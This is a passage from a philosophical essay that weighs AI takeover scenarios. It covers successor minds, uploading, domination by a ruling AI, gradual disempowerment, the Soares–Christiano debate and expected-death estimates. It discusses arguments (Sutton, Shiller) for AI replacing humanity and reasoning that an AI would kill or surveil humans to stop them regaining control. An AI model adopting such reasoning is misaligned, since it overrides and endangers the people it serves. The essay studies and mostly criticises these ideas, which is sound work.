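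Scheffler (2018), in *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, argues that our present attachments give us powerful reasons to want the chain of generations to continue in conditions where people can flourish. He thinks that valuing something normally involves wanting it to last. Our extinction would end singing, family celebrations and jokes, and we would regret losing them whether or not total happiness fell.

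A variant of Scheffler's scenario fits Newly made. Suppose that thirty days after your death an AI will kill everyone and then create ten billion simulated people with good lives. A composer might be consoled to know that they would play her music. A cancer researcher probably wouldn't be, since the patients she was working for would be dead and the new people might never have cancer. A father would find no comfort in strangers who had taken his daughter's place. This suggests that we care about the particular people and practices that connect our lives to the future, so strangers who resemble us would be only a partial substitute.

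Scheffler's main explanation for the reaction is that our lives get meaning from contributing to humanity's future. Metz (2016), in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, thinks our attachment to humanity explains it better. The difference matters in Reserve, where the composer can contribute nothing to the few surviving humans, whom the AI has sealed off, but can still be glad that they survive.

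These reactions are guesses about how people would feel. Even if accurate, they might show only that we are used to having successors. People can also form attachments to successors who aren't human. If a couple brought up an artificial child, taught her their songs and quarrelled with her about her friends, it would be strange for them to say that they had no successors.

### The case for stepping aside

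Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *Mind Children* (1988) that the human line could continue through intelligent machines instead of human bodies. For most of life's history, he observed, parents passed on little except their genes. Humans also hand down language, skills and knowledge, and this cultural inheritance now matters more to how we live than any recent change in our DNA. Intelligent machines could inherit all of it without inheriting our genes. He expected them to work for us for a while, then leave for the wider universe while we, like aged parents, "silently fade away".

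Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training AI by reward), has been blunter. In a talk quoted in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, he asks his audience whether it would be "so bad" if AIs took over and killed us all. He notes that we succeeded earlier species, and he finds it arrogant to suppose that our form should last for ever.

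Sutton is right that no form of life is guaranteed to last. But earlier humans are our ancestors, and most of them gave way to us by having slightly different children. The Neanderthals, whom our ancestors largely displaced, are a closer parallel to his scenario, and it is hardly arrogant to think their disappearance may have been a loss. Moravec's comparison with parents also fails here, because fading away in old age is very different from being murdered by one's children.

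Yudkowsky and Soares accept that humanity should one day build minds greater than its own. They object that a hastily built superintelligence wouldn't necessarily have experiences, and that even a sentient one would be unlikely to want a universe full of flourishing minds. They also think that most possible minds don't value diversity, so giving such a mind unlimited power would prevent other kinds of mind from existing. They therefore disagree with Sutton largely about what the successors would be like.

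The most careful argument for replacement, Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, avoids both problems. It assumes that we will be able to build artificial minds with any morally relevant trait we like, including consciousness and love, and without human faults such as cruelty. The argument then has three steps.

1. It would be wrong to gain a little now by making future generations much worse off, for instance by overheating the planet. This holds even though our choice changes which people are born, so that the victims would not have existed otherwise.
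2. If we may not choose a much worse future for a small gain, we should also choose a much better one when the cost to us is small. Because different people will exist depending on what we do, there is no fixed set of future people whom we could either harm or merely fail to help.
3. The Earth's resources are finite, and artificial beings could turn them into better lives than ours. So we should let our species come to an end and leave the resources to them.

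Shiller rules out force and suicide, and wouldn't forbid anyone to have children. Each generation would be smaller than the last, and the final humans would have their artificial descendants for company. Some critics say that our imperfections give life its depth, but he answers that designers could give artificial beings any imperfections that are good for them. He doubts that improving humans would work as well as creating new beings, and says human bodies would still need a great deal of food and land. He adds that if diversity matters, artificial beings could be more varied than we are, and we could keep a token number of humans in small communities.

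Shiller allows that the argument may work as a *reductio*, meaning that readers who can't accept the conclusion should give up one of the assumptions. If Scheffler is right, the second step is weaker than it looks, because the duty applies only when it requires a small sacrifice from us, and the end of the human line might take much of the meaning out of living people's lives. That depends on whether people could come to regard artificial descendants as their own, which nobody can yet know. Cohen would reject the third step, because resources that support existing people aren't free for a better use merely because one exists. Shiller mentions that we might have some irreplaceable value, but says it isn't easy to see what it would be. Cohen could answer that an irreplaceable thing needn't have a special ingredient, just as a father can refuse to exchange his daughter without first finding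 a quality that only she has.

### Prejudice or loyalty

According to a New York Times report that Yudkowsky and Soares quote, the Google co-founder Larry Page once told Elon Musk that humans would merge with machines, that many kinds of intelligence would compete, and that the best would win. Musk replied that the machines would destroy humanity. Page, exasperated, called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over the digital life of the future. This is a newspaper's account of a private conversation, but the charge is serious. The philosopher Peter Singer made the word "speciesism" famous in the 1970s by comparing indifference to animal suffering with racism and sexism.

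The English philosopher Bernard Williams thought the comparison was mistaken. In *The Human Prejudice*, a University of Oregon lecture announcement, he says that critics of our concern for humanity try to "project human attitudes onto the universe". In *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Grau (2016) reconstructs Williams as arguing that nothing matters from the point of view of the universe, because the universe has no point of view. On this account, human beings matter more *to us*, and they don't need to matter more to the universe.

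Some critics of favouring humans would instead value rationality or self-awareness wherever it occurs. Williams asks why those traits should count. If they count because we care about them, then humanity counts too, since we also care about it. A critic who says the traits are simply better is assuming a kind of value that doesn't depend on what anyone cares about. Williams adds that racists usually support their attitude with false claims, for example about intelligence, while people who favour humans openly give "it's a human being" as their reason.

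Williams tests the idea with aliens who are wiser than us and want to rid us, painlessly, of our prejudices and many of our cultural peculiarities. He thinks people who resisted would be like an ethnic group defending its identity against assimilation, and that loyalty to one's species is an intelligible ethical idea. Singer answers that if a fair-minded, well-informed judge found that removing our species was the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, we should do what is right rather than side with our tribe, though he thinks a judge would never actually find this. Julian Savulescu, another critic, says that in such a case we might have a moral reason to create superior lives instead of continuing the human line, though self-interest could still make it rational to resist.

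Savulescu also argues that species membership is an arbitrary fact about chromosomes and interbreeding. If we discovered that half the people we know are made of silicon, we probably wouldn't treat them differently, so he concludes that being human isn't what we care about. Grau replies that we would still call our silicon neighbours human, because the everyday idea of a human being is much older than genetics and doesn't depend on it. His reply works, but it weakens the objection to replacing our bodies. If our silicon neighbours are human in the sense that matters, uploads who remember growing up among us could be human too. The people in Newly made are a borderline case, since they would share our kind of mind but not our history.

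Williams's argument shows that we can resist replacement without being confused or bigoted. It doesn't show that our loss would matter to anyone who isn't human, and an AI loyal to its own kind could defend itself in the same words. *It's OK to be biased towards humans*, a forum post that answers Sutton, accepts this and says that our values have to stop somewhere, so they may as well stop with us. But its author would welcome peaceful, artistic aliens because they share qualities that make people worth caring about, and the simulated people in Newly made would have those qualities too.

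The charge of speciesism is misplaced in the test cases, where the AI has killed people. A man can object to an AI killing his family without believing that humans matter more than machines, since he would object just as much if the killers were human.

### The body, the line and the killing

The table shows how these views apply to the three cases, assuming that software minds have experiences. Several entries extend the philosophers' arguments to situations they didn't discuss.

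| View | Newly made | Reserve | Chosen uploading | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence views (Torres) | Exactly as bad as the deaths | Nearly as bad, since nearly everyone dies | Nothing wrong | The killing |
| Embodiment (Merleau-Ponty, Thompson) | Minds of a different kind from ours | Human minds remain | The uploads lose part of what made their minds human | The missing body |
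| Jonas | Responsible beings may remain, but not living ones | Fails if the captives are no longer responsible | Too great a gamble if everyone goes | The end of responsible, living beings |
| Cohen | Destroys something valuable for a substitute | Keeps a remnant, perhaps in altered form | Keeps the people but gives up their bodily way of life | The loss of a particular existing thing |
| Scheffler | The chain breaks, though some of our culture may survive | The chain continues, but much of what we value has gone | The chain continues if uploads have and raise children | The broken line |
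| Williams | An attack on our own kind | People may rightly resist | No clear objection | Destruction or change by outsiders |
| Shiller | The killing is wrong, though the new lives may be very good | A token population is enough, but killing to get there is wrong | No objection | The killing |

We can separate the three objections further by changing Newly made one feature at a time. Suppose the AI kills everyone, then grows human babies from frozen embryos and has machines bring them up. The new people have human bodies, belong to our species and can have living children of their own. This would satisfy someone who cared only about the species, but most people would find it almost as monstrous as the original case. The killing must therefore account for much of the horror, and living bodies do little to reduce it.

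Suppose that nobody kills anyone. The last humans die in old age after freely choosing to have no children, and a century later the AI creates its simulated people. The horror is gone, and Narveson would say that nothing bad has happened. Others will still regret that nobody handed anything on. If the last humans had brought up the simulated people, as Moravec imagined, much of that regret would disappear. The line of descent seems to matter to many of us, and upbringing can continue it without genes.

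The people the last humans raised would still have no living bodies. Any remaining sadness would be for the body itself, and opinions vary most about how much this matters. A follower of Thompson would see it as a large loss, perhaps the loss of human minds altogether, while a convinced functionalist might feel something like the sadness of leaving an old house. I think the body gives people a good reason to refuse uploading for themselves, but only a weak reason to call other people's free choice of it a catastrophe, unless Jonas's fear of an irreversible mistake proves justified.

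In Reserve, the human body survives and a small population continues the human line. Shiller remarks that a token population would be enough to preserve the species, so if that were all that mattered, Reserve would lose very little. Hardly anyone who worries about extinction would agree, which suggests that they care about more than the species. For Scheffler, this would be singing, friendship and family life continuing under conditions that let people flourish, and a few captives might keep up only some of that.

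If uploading is voluntary, people needn't agree on whether their bodies are essential to them. Those who think so can stay behind and raise children as their ancestors did, so the species and the old way of life would continue alongside the new one. This would meet Jonas's demand without stopping anybody from uploading. But the uploads might own most of the computers and factories and think much faster than the people who stayed, who would then be safe only as long as the uploads chose to leave them in peace.

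## Who controls the future of the beings that remain

The uploads in Scanned, the captives in Reserve and the people who stay behind in Chosen uploading are safe only while someone more powerful leaves them in peace.

Scanned and Chosen uploading could look identical from inside, with the same people living on the same simulated streets. But the residents of Chosen uploading can rewrite the simulation's rules, build a second simulation or make themselves new bodies, while those in Scanned can do these things only if the AI lets them.

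### A kind master is still a master

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes slaves whose well-meaning master mostly leaves them alone. If freedom means only that nobody interferes with you, these slaves are fairly free, and a slave becomes freer as he learns to keep his master in a good mood. Many people find both conclusions absurd. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, wrote that he hated slavery itself and "not its mere incidents".

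The Princeton philosopher Philip Pettit finds a different idea of freedom in ancient Rome. The Romans, he told *Persuasion*, thought that having a master made you unfree, however gentle he was. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says that an agent dominates you if it can interfere in your choices at will, even if it never does. If your employer could fire you for your political opinions but lets you say what you like at election time, you speak with permission rather than freely. Domination is most serious when the power extends to what Pettit calls the basic liberties, such as choosing where to live and whom to associate with. He suggests that people have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

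For Pettit, interference includes removing an option, replacing it with a worse one, misrepresenting it, or threatening to do any of these. The operator of a simulation can do them all. It can delete the road out of town, make leaving painful, change what a resident remembers about the world outside, or threaten to stop the program. It could also edit the resident until she no longer wanted to leave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on domination says that masters usually control how their slaves act or the conditions in which they act, but no human slaveholder has also controlled the weather, the laws of nature and the slave's memory, as the operator could.

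On Pettit's account, domination doesn't depend on whether anyone notices it. If the AI in Scanned hid the move, the uploads might wrongly believe that they were citizens of a free country. The AI needn't have experiences to dominate them. Pettit allows that artificial and collective agents can dominate people, and he defines an agent as a system that reliably achieves its goals in varying circumstances, guided by its picture of the world. A simple program that deletes anyone who tries to contact the outside might qualify, provided it can register that it has this power.

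Pettit also distinguishes living under an agent who could interfere from living in a world where such an agent might appear. In the ending where the AI leaves the uploads alone, it no longer dominates them if it has gone and can't return, even though aliens might arrive or the machines might fail. But if the first uploads to master the environment become dictators, as in that story, they dominate everyone else.

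The philosopher Niko Kolodny, Pettit's opponent in the paper, thinks the deeper complaint is about being another person's inferior. He holds that this relation exists only between natural persons, so an AI couldn't make anyone its inferior in his sense, though he accepts that being subject to an alien power may be objectionable. His view implies that the human dictators would be worse rulers than the AI. Some people might find it more humiliating to obey a former neighbour than a machine, but the machine could erase them just as easily.

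A harder objection is that domination may be only insecurity under another name. Human masters have moods and die, and their heirs may be cruel. But if the AI were certain to stay kind, the uploads would be safer from interference than the citizens of any democracy. Republicans reply that they aim to reduce the master's power, not to improve his character. Scanned argues that the uploads' lives would still reflect the AI's idea of what is good for them. If their own ideas changed, nothing would have to change in their lives unless the AI agreed.

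The encyclopedia's example of a colony fits Reserve well. An empire governs the colony without giving its people any say, but rarely interferes. After the colony wins independence, its new government passes many more laws than the empire did, yet few people would say the colonists had become less free. Critics point out that parents also have great power over their children, and that this is usually good for the children. But the AI's power in Reserve never ends and nobody can appeal against it, whereas most parents expect their power to end and courts can take a child away from an abusive home.

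### Losing power without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose control of their future without any AI seizing it. They think economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people can vote, strike and boycott, but perhaps more because these systems need people in order to function. In the United States, about 60% of national output goes to pay for labour, and household spending makes up around 70% of the economy, so firms have to attract workers and please customers.

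If AI systems could do nearly all the work more cheaply, firms that kept their human staff would lose out to firms that didn't. Households would lose their wages, and with them the purchasing power that made firms cater to them. A government that taxed AI companies would have less need for educated, cooperative citizens, much as some oil-rich states can ignore theirs, and automated police and soldiers wouldn't refuse its orders. Ideas that ruined the communities holding them have tended to die out with those communities, but if AI systems created and passed on ideas, harmful ones could outlive the people they harmed.

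People might try to use one of these systems to repair another, but this can just move the problem. If the state gave everyone an income to replace their wages, for example, people would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. All of this could happen without any AI plotting it, even if every AI did exactly what its user asked.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two forms of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable and may even become richer, but their share of influence shrinks until almost all economic activity serves AI systems. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are more expressive than ever but have little influence in the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford land, energy and food, or live like cattle on an industrial farm, inside systems they neither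 understand nor influence. Kulveit and colleagues consider even relative disempowerment an enormous loss of human potential. They think the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible, which would make it permanent disempowerment in Sienicki and Sienicki's sense.

The argument rests on plausible incentives and historical parallels. Its claim that people would lose influence is easier to accept than its claim that they could never regain it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A long pause would give voters and governments time to react while firms and armies still needed people. Kulveit and colleagues answer that economic power brings political and cultural influence, so the ability to react would shrink too. They also admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping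 the process.

The same process could turn Chosen uploading into something close to Scanned. The uploads would need power stations, replacement chips and defences against attack, and it would be convenient to let AI systems manage all of these. Every step could be voluntary, yet after a few centuries the uploads might not know how to run their own world without the AI.

### Soares and Christiano on slight care

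If an AI already holds all the power, people's lives depend on what it does out of any remaining care for them. Soares and Christiano argued about this in 2023, in the same discussion as Christiano's example of cows. Christiano used "kindness" to mean caring about what the weak creatures that happen to exist actually want, enough to make a trivial effort for them but not a large sacrifice.

Christiano began with humans, the only highly intelligent minds we have observed. He thinks that people collectively would spend well over a millionth of their resources on the wishes of weaker creatures, so it would be odd to be confident that an AI wouldn't spend even a trillionth. AI systems also learn by imitating people who are often kind, and their training rewards them for seeming kind. Christiano still estimated about a 50% chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people. He objected that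 Soares and Yudkowsky wrote as though death were nearly certain.

Soares agreed that an AI spending a trillionth of its resources on people's preferences, in precisely the right way, might well give those now alive an enjoyable future. But he thought most of the many ways to satisfy someone's preferences would go badly. If an AI granted people's wishes, perhaps only the most careful people would still be alive and well afterwards. He asked whether an AI trying to satisfy a baby's preferences would let the baby grow up. He suspected that if we met some immature aliens, we would be more inclined to teach them the meaning of friendship than to give them what they wanted. An AI might be similarly inclined to improve us by its own standards.

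Christiano answered that people trying to help someone normally try something else if they learn that she hates the proposed help. He imagined two members of a weaker species discussing the arrival of humans. One hopes the humans will leave them alone with a trillionth of the universe. The other is sure that humans would impose changes about as bad as murder. Christiano thought the second was wrong about most people, who would ask the creatures what they wanted and learn that they didn't want to die.

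Soares replied that he worried about help that people would accept. Someone might endorse every step of a process and still end up in a condition she would have rejected at the start. He gave the example that some teenagers with foolish philosophies would permanently commit themselves to them if they could. To prevent this, an AI would have to work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Soares doubted that many minds would care about that, even if they cared about satisfying preferences in some sense.

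Christiano said that an AI wouldn't need to go so far just to avoid killing everyone, because ordinary respect for someone's wishes already includes respect for her autonomy. Another participant added that anyone afraid of ruining a weaker species could leave it alone. The conversation made Soares more inclined to think that an AI might keep existing humans and warp them in a direction it preferred, rather than kill them. He thought Christiano's argument supported a chance of at least one in a thousand.

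Christiano has the better argument about death, since an AI that cared at all about what we want would quickly discover that we want to live. Soares's examples work better as a warning about what could happen to the survivors. Another participant asked why an AI with a trillionth part of kindness might not also have a trillionth part of pleasure in having power over others. Christiano accepted that an AI might care about us in ways that conflicted with our wishes.

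Even Christiano's considerate AI makes the decision itself after consulting people. In a later discussion of the same question, one commenter argued that humans became good at caring for one another partly because those receiving care could object and make the carers change. Uploads could object but couldn't make the AI change.

In an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that niceness involves responding directly to what others want, so that the mere fact that they don't want to die is a reason not to kill them. It also means helping them on their own terms when that takes few resources, and not enslaving or oppressing them. It doesn't require serving every wish, such as a sadist's. In his view, having better goals than Clippy, an imaginary AI that wants only paperclips, isn't enough to make us nicer. Someone who wanted only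 to fill the universe with pleasure would have the same reason as Clippy to take us apart, because our atoms could produce more pleasure in another arrangement.

By this standard the AI in Newly made or Simplified isn't even slightly nice to us. It likes having human-like beings around, as a collector likes stamps, but no living person's wishes affected what it did. The AI in Scanned is harder to judge, because it kept the particular people who existed but didn't ask them. In Reserve, an AI that altered its captives to make them content would be changing their wishes when it should be responding to them.

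### The price of leaving people where they are

Lack of resources would be a poor excuse for not asking. The Sun gives off about $3.8 \times 10^{26}$ watts, of which about $1.7 \times 10^{17}$ watts, or roughly one part in two billion, reaches the Earth. In the post *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares warned that the living world would freeze if an AI enclosed the Sun to collect its energy. But the AI could leave a gap for the Earth's light and lose only that fraction.

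A trillionth of the Sun's output is about $4 \times 10^{14}$ watts. That is far too little to keep the Earth warm, but it is nearly 50 kilowatts for each of eight billion people, about twenty times the power humanity uses today, and could support people in shelters or as uploads. This helps explain why Christiano thought that at a trillionth part of kindness it mattered whether people died or lived on as stored or simulated minds, whereas at a billionth nobody would have to die.

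These figures concern only one star. An AI that reached other stars could spare the Earth's sunlight by giving up a far smaller fraction of its total energy. The larger sacrifice would probably be the short delay that Greenblatt estimated, because the AI would have to build factories more slowly to avoid wrecking the climate. Christiano calculated that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and observed that people would spend much more than that on many things, including respect for gods they don't believe in.

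Humans might not survive, however, even if keeping them alive took few resources. If several AIs were at war, a delay of a few days could decide which of them won, and perhaps none would risk it for our sake. One participant in the discussion *1/trillion kindness seems to directly imply a small utopia* suggests that slightly kind AIs could also kill people because they fail to coordinate, want as many resources as possible, or feel spite as well as kindness. Competition could also favour AIs that use no resources on us, until the kind ones have no power.

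### A partial success or a catastrophe

Suppose the AI does leave the gap. Eight billion people keep the Earth, with their bodies, families and cities, and the AI takes everything else forever. Whether this is a partial success depends on what one compares it with.

One commenter under *But why would the AI kill us?* wrote that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls the "cosmic endowment", the stars and galaxies that a civilisation from Earth could reach. Compared with death, living on Earth under the AI preserves nearly everything they care about. The commenter added that someone who mainly regrets losing the galaxies shouldn't frighten others by predicting their deaths, just as climate activists shouldn't claim that one missed emissions target will kill everyone.

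Soares didn't want to argue about whether we would end up in an alien zoo or on an asteroid converted into a computer, because he thought the difference hardly mattered beside the loss of everything humanity could have had in the wider universe. He agreed that it would be wrong to say "humanity will die" if he meant that humanity would be confined to the solar system, but he thought that outcome unlikely. He also expected that most people who say they care only about pleasant lives for themselves and their families would change their minds on reflection, but this is a guess, and his opponents could guess the opposite.

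One can use both comparisons. Christiano argued for better odds of survival, but he also wrote that he cares a great deal about whether humanity builds a flourishing civilisation and that a takeover would be a serious and irreversible mistake even if it didn't kill billions.

Carlsmith separates two wrongs that a takeover usually combines, killing people and depriving them of the galaxies. He imagines a group of honest, hard-working humans who love making paperclips, and who slowly and legally become more powerful than everyone else combined. They respect other people's rights and leave them ample space, but use nearly all the universe's resources for paperclips. Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but more like losing a race to settle empty land than like being invaded.

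An AI that seizes power and then spares the Earth has still invaded, however generous it is afterwards. The outcome can be called a "partial success" because some of the care its makers hoped to instil survived training, and because it is better than "Nothing left". But that doesn't excuse the seizure, and people on the spared Earth might one day want something the AI refuses to allow.

### Consent, exit, self-government and recovery

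Four tests help show how much control the remaining beings have. The table applies them to the cases where someone remains who could want control, and to the comfortable version of gradual disempowerment.

| Outcome | Did they consent? | Can they leave? | Do they govern themselves? | Can they recover lost power? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanned | No | Only if the AI allows it | At most inside the simulation | No |
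| Newly made | They didn't exist to be asked | Only if the AI allows it | At most inside the simulation | No, and they may not know that humans ever had power |
| Simplified | They didn't exist to be asked | Only if the AI allows it, and they may not want to | Probably beyond their abilities | No |
| Reserve | No | No | At most inside the enclosure | No |
| Relative disempowerment | To many small steps, but not to the result | Less and less | In form, but less and less in practice | At first, but perhaps not later |
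| Chosen uploading | Yes | Yes, while they can still make bodies or other computers | Yes | Yes, while they understand and control their machines |

Consent has to come before the change, from people who could have refused. An AI that can edit minds can obtain any agreement it likes afterwards, so the uploads' later approval in Scanned proves little. Prior consent isn't enough on its own. In Pettit's example, which the encyclopedia repeats, Andrea gives Bob the key to her drinks cupboard and tells him not to return it without 24 hours' notice, however much she begs. Bob has power over her, but she set the terms and he answers to her. If a population voted to put an AI in charge but kept no way to dismiss it, the AI would still be their master, even though they chose it. The vote also could not bind people who were not yet born.

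The chance to leave is one thing Kolodny thinks can make unequal power less objectionable. An upload can leave only if she can run on a computer the AI doesn't control. Kolodny notes that escaping the jurisdiction of every state is nearly impossible, but a refugee can at least reach a state with different rulers. If one AI controlled all the matter within reach, an upload's only real exit might be to have the AI switch her off, and an AI fixed on having contented humans around might refuse.

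Self-government can be real but limited. The uploads in Scanned might elect a council that sets taxes and settles disputes, while the AI decides whether the computers keep running. *Republicanism* gives two accounts of what would make such power less arbitrary: control by reliable rules that everybody knows, or control by the people subject to it. If the AI bound itself to rules it could never change, it might satisfy the first account but not the second, and the uploads would be safe from its whims but unable to alter the rules. If it could rewrite the rules whenever it liked, it would satisfy neither.

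The chance to recover lost power matters most when people have made a mistake. If free uploads came to regret giving up their bodies, they could grow new ones, and if their government became a tyranny, they might overthrow it. Recovery would require knowledge of the outside world, tools that the ruler can't switch off, and the ability to use them. The captives in Reserve might have the ability but not the tools, while the AI in Simplified never gave its creatures the ability.

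An AI would have a strong reason to prevent people from regaining control. Soares argued that people who had built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first, so killing them would be safer than watching them. A commenter answered that an AI could assign several superintelligent police officers to each human using little more than the resources needed to feed that person. If that is right, the AI wouldn't need to kill anyone for its own safety, but the surveillance would also stop people from ever taking back control.

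## Reaching a verdict when the answers are uncertain

Nobody yet knows whether software can have experiences, and people who agree on that question still disagree about what a simulated life is worth. Someone comparing a future of newly made beings with the one humanity would otherwise have had can't wait for these questions to be settled, but they can assign a probability to each possible answer and see what follows.

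### A worked valuation of Newly made

Give the human future a value of 1, and suppose the AI creates as many new people as that future would have contained. Now take three invented figures. There is a 0.5 chance that the new people have experiences. If they do, each of their lives is worth 0.4 of a human life, perhaps because the AI gave them a false past and runs their world. Finally, the person making the judgement has a credence (a degree of belief between 0 and 1) of 0.7 that successors without living bodies count at all. The expected value of Newly made is then

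$$0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.7 = 0.14$$

This 86% loss is an existential catastrophe on Greaves's measure if the threshold is 50%, but not if it is 90%.

The figure of 0.14 is an average. On these figures, Newly made has a 0.35 chance of being worth 0.4 and a 0.65 chance of being worth nothing, so anyone especially anxious to avoid a worthless future has a reason to rate it below that average.

Evidence might change the 0.5. The specialists whom Caviola and Saad surveyed gave a median probability of 90% that digital minds are possible in principle, and using 0.9 instead raises the answer to about 0.25. But we can't find out by experiment whether bodiless successors count.

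Multiplying the figures assumes that the doubts are independent, which they probably aren't. Someone who thinks minds need living bodies may therefore doubt both that software has experiences and that bodiless beings count. The answer is 0.20 if the two doubts overlap as much as possible and 0.08 if they overlap as little as possible. It is also easy to count the missing body twice, by lowering the value of the lives to 0.4 because of it and then multiplying by 0.7 as well.

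### Ten times as many people

If the AI makes ten times as many new people, the result is 1.4, and Newly made comes out better than the human future, even though the individual minds are the same and the AI has still killed eight billion people. The verdict changes when the new population is about seven times the size of the human one. The calculation leaves out the killing, so at most it measures how good the resulting world is.

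An AI that cared only slightly about humans would also be unlikely to create that many people if humans could otherwise have settled the galaxies. If it used a trillionth of the available resources for the new people, and value grows in proportion to resources, Newly made would be worth about $10^{-13}$ of the human future. But if humans would otherwise have stayed on Earth, even an AI that cared slightly might create ten times as many people. So the verdict may depend more on whether we expected our descendants to leave the solar system than on anything about minds.

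The step from 0.14 to 1.4 also assumes the total view, which leads to the Repugnant Conclusion, so many people will want to hedge. Suppose someone gives the total view a credence of 0.5, and otherwise believes that enlarging the population beyond the size of the human future adds nothing. Newly made is then worth

$$0.14 \times (0.5 \times 10 + 0.5) = 0.77$$

and the human future is better again. But this only postpones the reversal until the new population is about 13 times the size of the human one. If the credence in the total view is only 0.01, the reversal comes at about 615 times. Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord examined this effect in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* (2017). They found that when populations are large enough, someone who maximises expected moral value ends up acting on the total view, or one of its close relatives, even if she thinks it is probably false.

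### Uncertainty about morality itself

In the 2020 book *Moral Uncertainty*, the philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord argue that we should treat uncertainty about morality much as we treat uncertainty about facts. A driver slows down at a blind corner although there is probably no child behind it. Similarly, someone who thinks eating meat is probably fine but might be seriously wrong has a reason to avoid it. Where moral theories measure value on a common scale, they recommend averaging the theories' verdicts, weighted by how likely one thinks each theory is to be true, as the sum for Newly made does.

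The weak point of the sum is its common scale, which gives the human future a value of 1 whether or not bodiless successors count. Someone who thinks that only embodied humans count may also think that their future matters much more than the rival theory allows. If it is worth 5 on that view and 1 on the other, its average value is $0.3 \times 5 + 0.7 \times 1 = 2.2$, and even the enlarged Newly made, at 1.4, is worse. There is no agreed way to choose between 1 and 5.

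When theories only rank the options, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord recommend a kind of vote. Each theory gives an option one point for every option it beats and takes away one for every option that beats it, and we weight the points by credence. Take three options: the human future, the enlarged Newly made and Nothing left. The theory that counts bodiless successors puts Newly made first, the human future second and Nothing left last. The other theory puts the human future first and the other two level. With credences of 0.7 and 0.3, the scores are:

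- Newly made: $0.7 \times 2 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 1.1$
- The human future: $0.7 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 2 = 0.6$
- Nothing left: $0.7 \times (-2) + 0.3 \times (-1) = -1.7$

Newly made still wins, but only if the credence that bodiless successors count is above 0.6, whether its population is ten times as large or a billion times as large. This scoring stops huge populations from swamping the verdict, but it doesn't account for how much is at stake on each theory. The result also depends on which options are on the list. Leaving out Nothing left, which nobody was thinking of choosing, lowers the cut-off from 0.6 to 0.5.

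MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord acknowledge that averaging lets a theory with enormous stakes dominate the rest. They point out that expected value calculations in ordinary decisions have the same problem, because a tiny chance of a huge prize can outweigh everything else. This is a fair reply to anyone who blames moral uncertainty in particular, but it leaves both problems unsolved. Other philosophers, including Elizabeth Harman, deny that our moral uncertainty affects what we ought to do. On their view, killing everyone to make happier minds is no less wrong because somebody is half persuaded by an argument for it.

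The calculation still helps show what a verdict depends on. We know far too little to say that Newly made is worth 0.14. We can more defensibly say that it is much worse than the human future unless the new population is several times larger and extra lives keep adding value at the same rate. A reader who rejects either condition can ignore the 1.4.

### One forecast with three headlines

Forecasts have a similar problem, even when the forecaster is sure about the philosophy. The weights below are invented and add up to 100. They assume that software minds can have experiences and that the creatures in Simplified are not members of *Homo sapiens*.

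| Outcome | Weight | Biological extinction | No human-like experience | Humans lose control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing left | 25 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Records | 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Puppets | 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scanned | 5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Newly made | 5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Simplified | 5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reserve | 15 | No | No | Yes |
| Humans in control | 30 | No | No | No |
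| **Total** | **100** | **55** | **40** | **70** |

A forecaster with these expectations could truthfully give a 40%, 55% or 70% chance of disaster. If three newspapers each reported a different figure, their readers would think three experts disagreed.

The totals also depend on philosophical assumptions. If software can't have experiences, Scanned and Newly made join the outcomes without human-like experience, which raises that total from 40 to 50, or to 55 if the beings in Simplified are software too. The total for biological extinction can rise even if nothing goes wrong. If everyone eventually chooses to upload in 10 of the 30 points assigned to humans staying in control, it rises from 55 to 65.

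Conversely, people who give the same figure may disagree. One forecaster may say 55% because she expects an empty universe, and another because he expects a galaxy of simulated people.

### Deaths after a takeover

Real estimates differ in all these ways. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs take over, about half of the people then alive will die in expectation, and that the chance of human extinction is about 25%. The 25% combines a 15% chance of extinction from the AIs' industrial expansion, 4% from AIs that want to kill people or change them beyond recognition, and 5% from the violence of the takeover. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds roughly another quarter of the population to the expected deaths.

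"Extinction" here means that every human is dead within 300 years because of the takeover. By Greenblatt's rules for counting deaths, Newly made is extinction, and so is Scanned if the uploads would reject what happened to them. He wouldn't call it extinction if people made an informed decision to die out or to become something very unlike humans, so Chosen uploading doesn't count.

A reader named Levin replied with very different estimates. He expected 89% of people to die if AIs took over. Without assuming a takeover, he gave a 29% chance that superintelligent AI kills everyone or leaves a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%.

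Most of this disagreement is about what would happen. Levin thinks that people facing boiling oceans would fight back, so an AI would either lose early or exterminate its opponents. He compares takeovers to airliner accidents. Most of those kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. Greenblatt gives more weight to the possibility that an AI would kill many people incidentally and spare the rest because sparing them takes few resources. The airliner comparison may be weak, because an AI, unlike a crash, may have preferences about who survives.

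Levin and Greenblatt also sort the outcomes differently. Levin groups extinction with the zoo because nearly everyone dies in both, so his 29% includes Nothing left and Reserve. The two figures look close only because Greenblatt's 25% excludes Reserve and, unlike Levin's, is conditional on a takeover.

### Christiano's several answers

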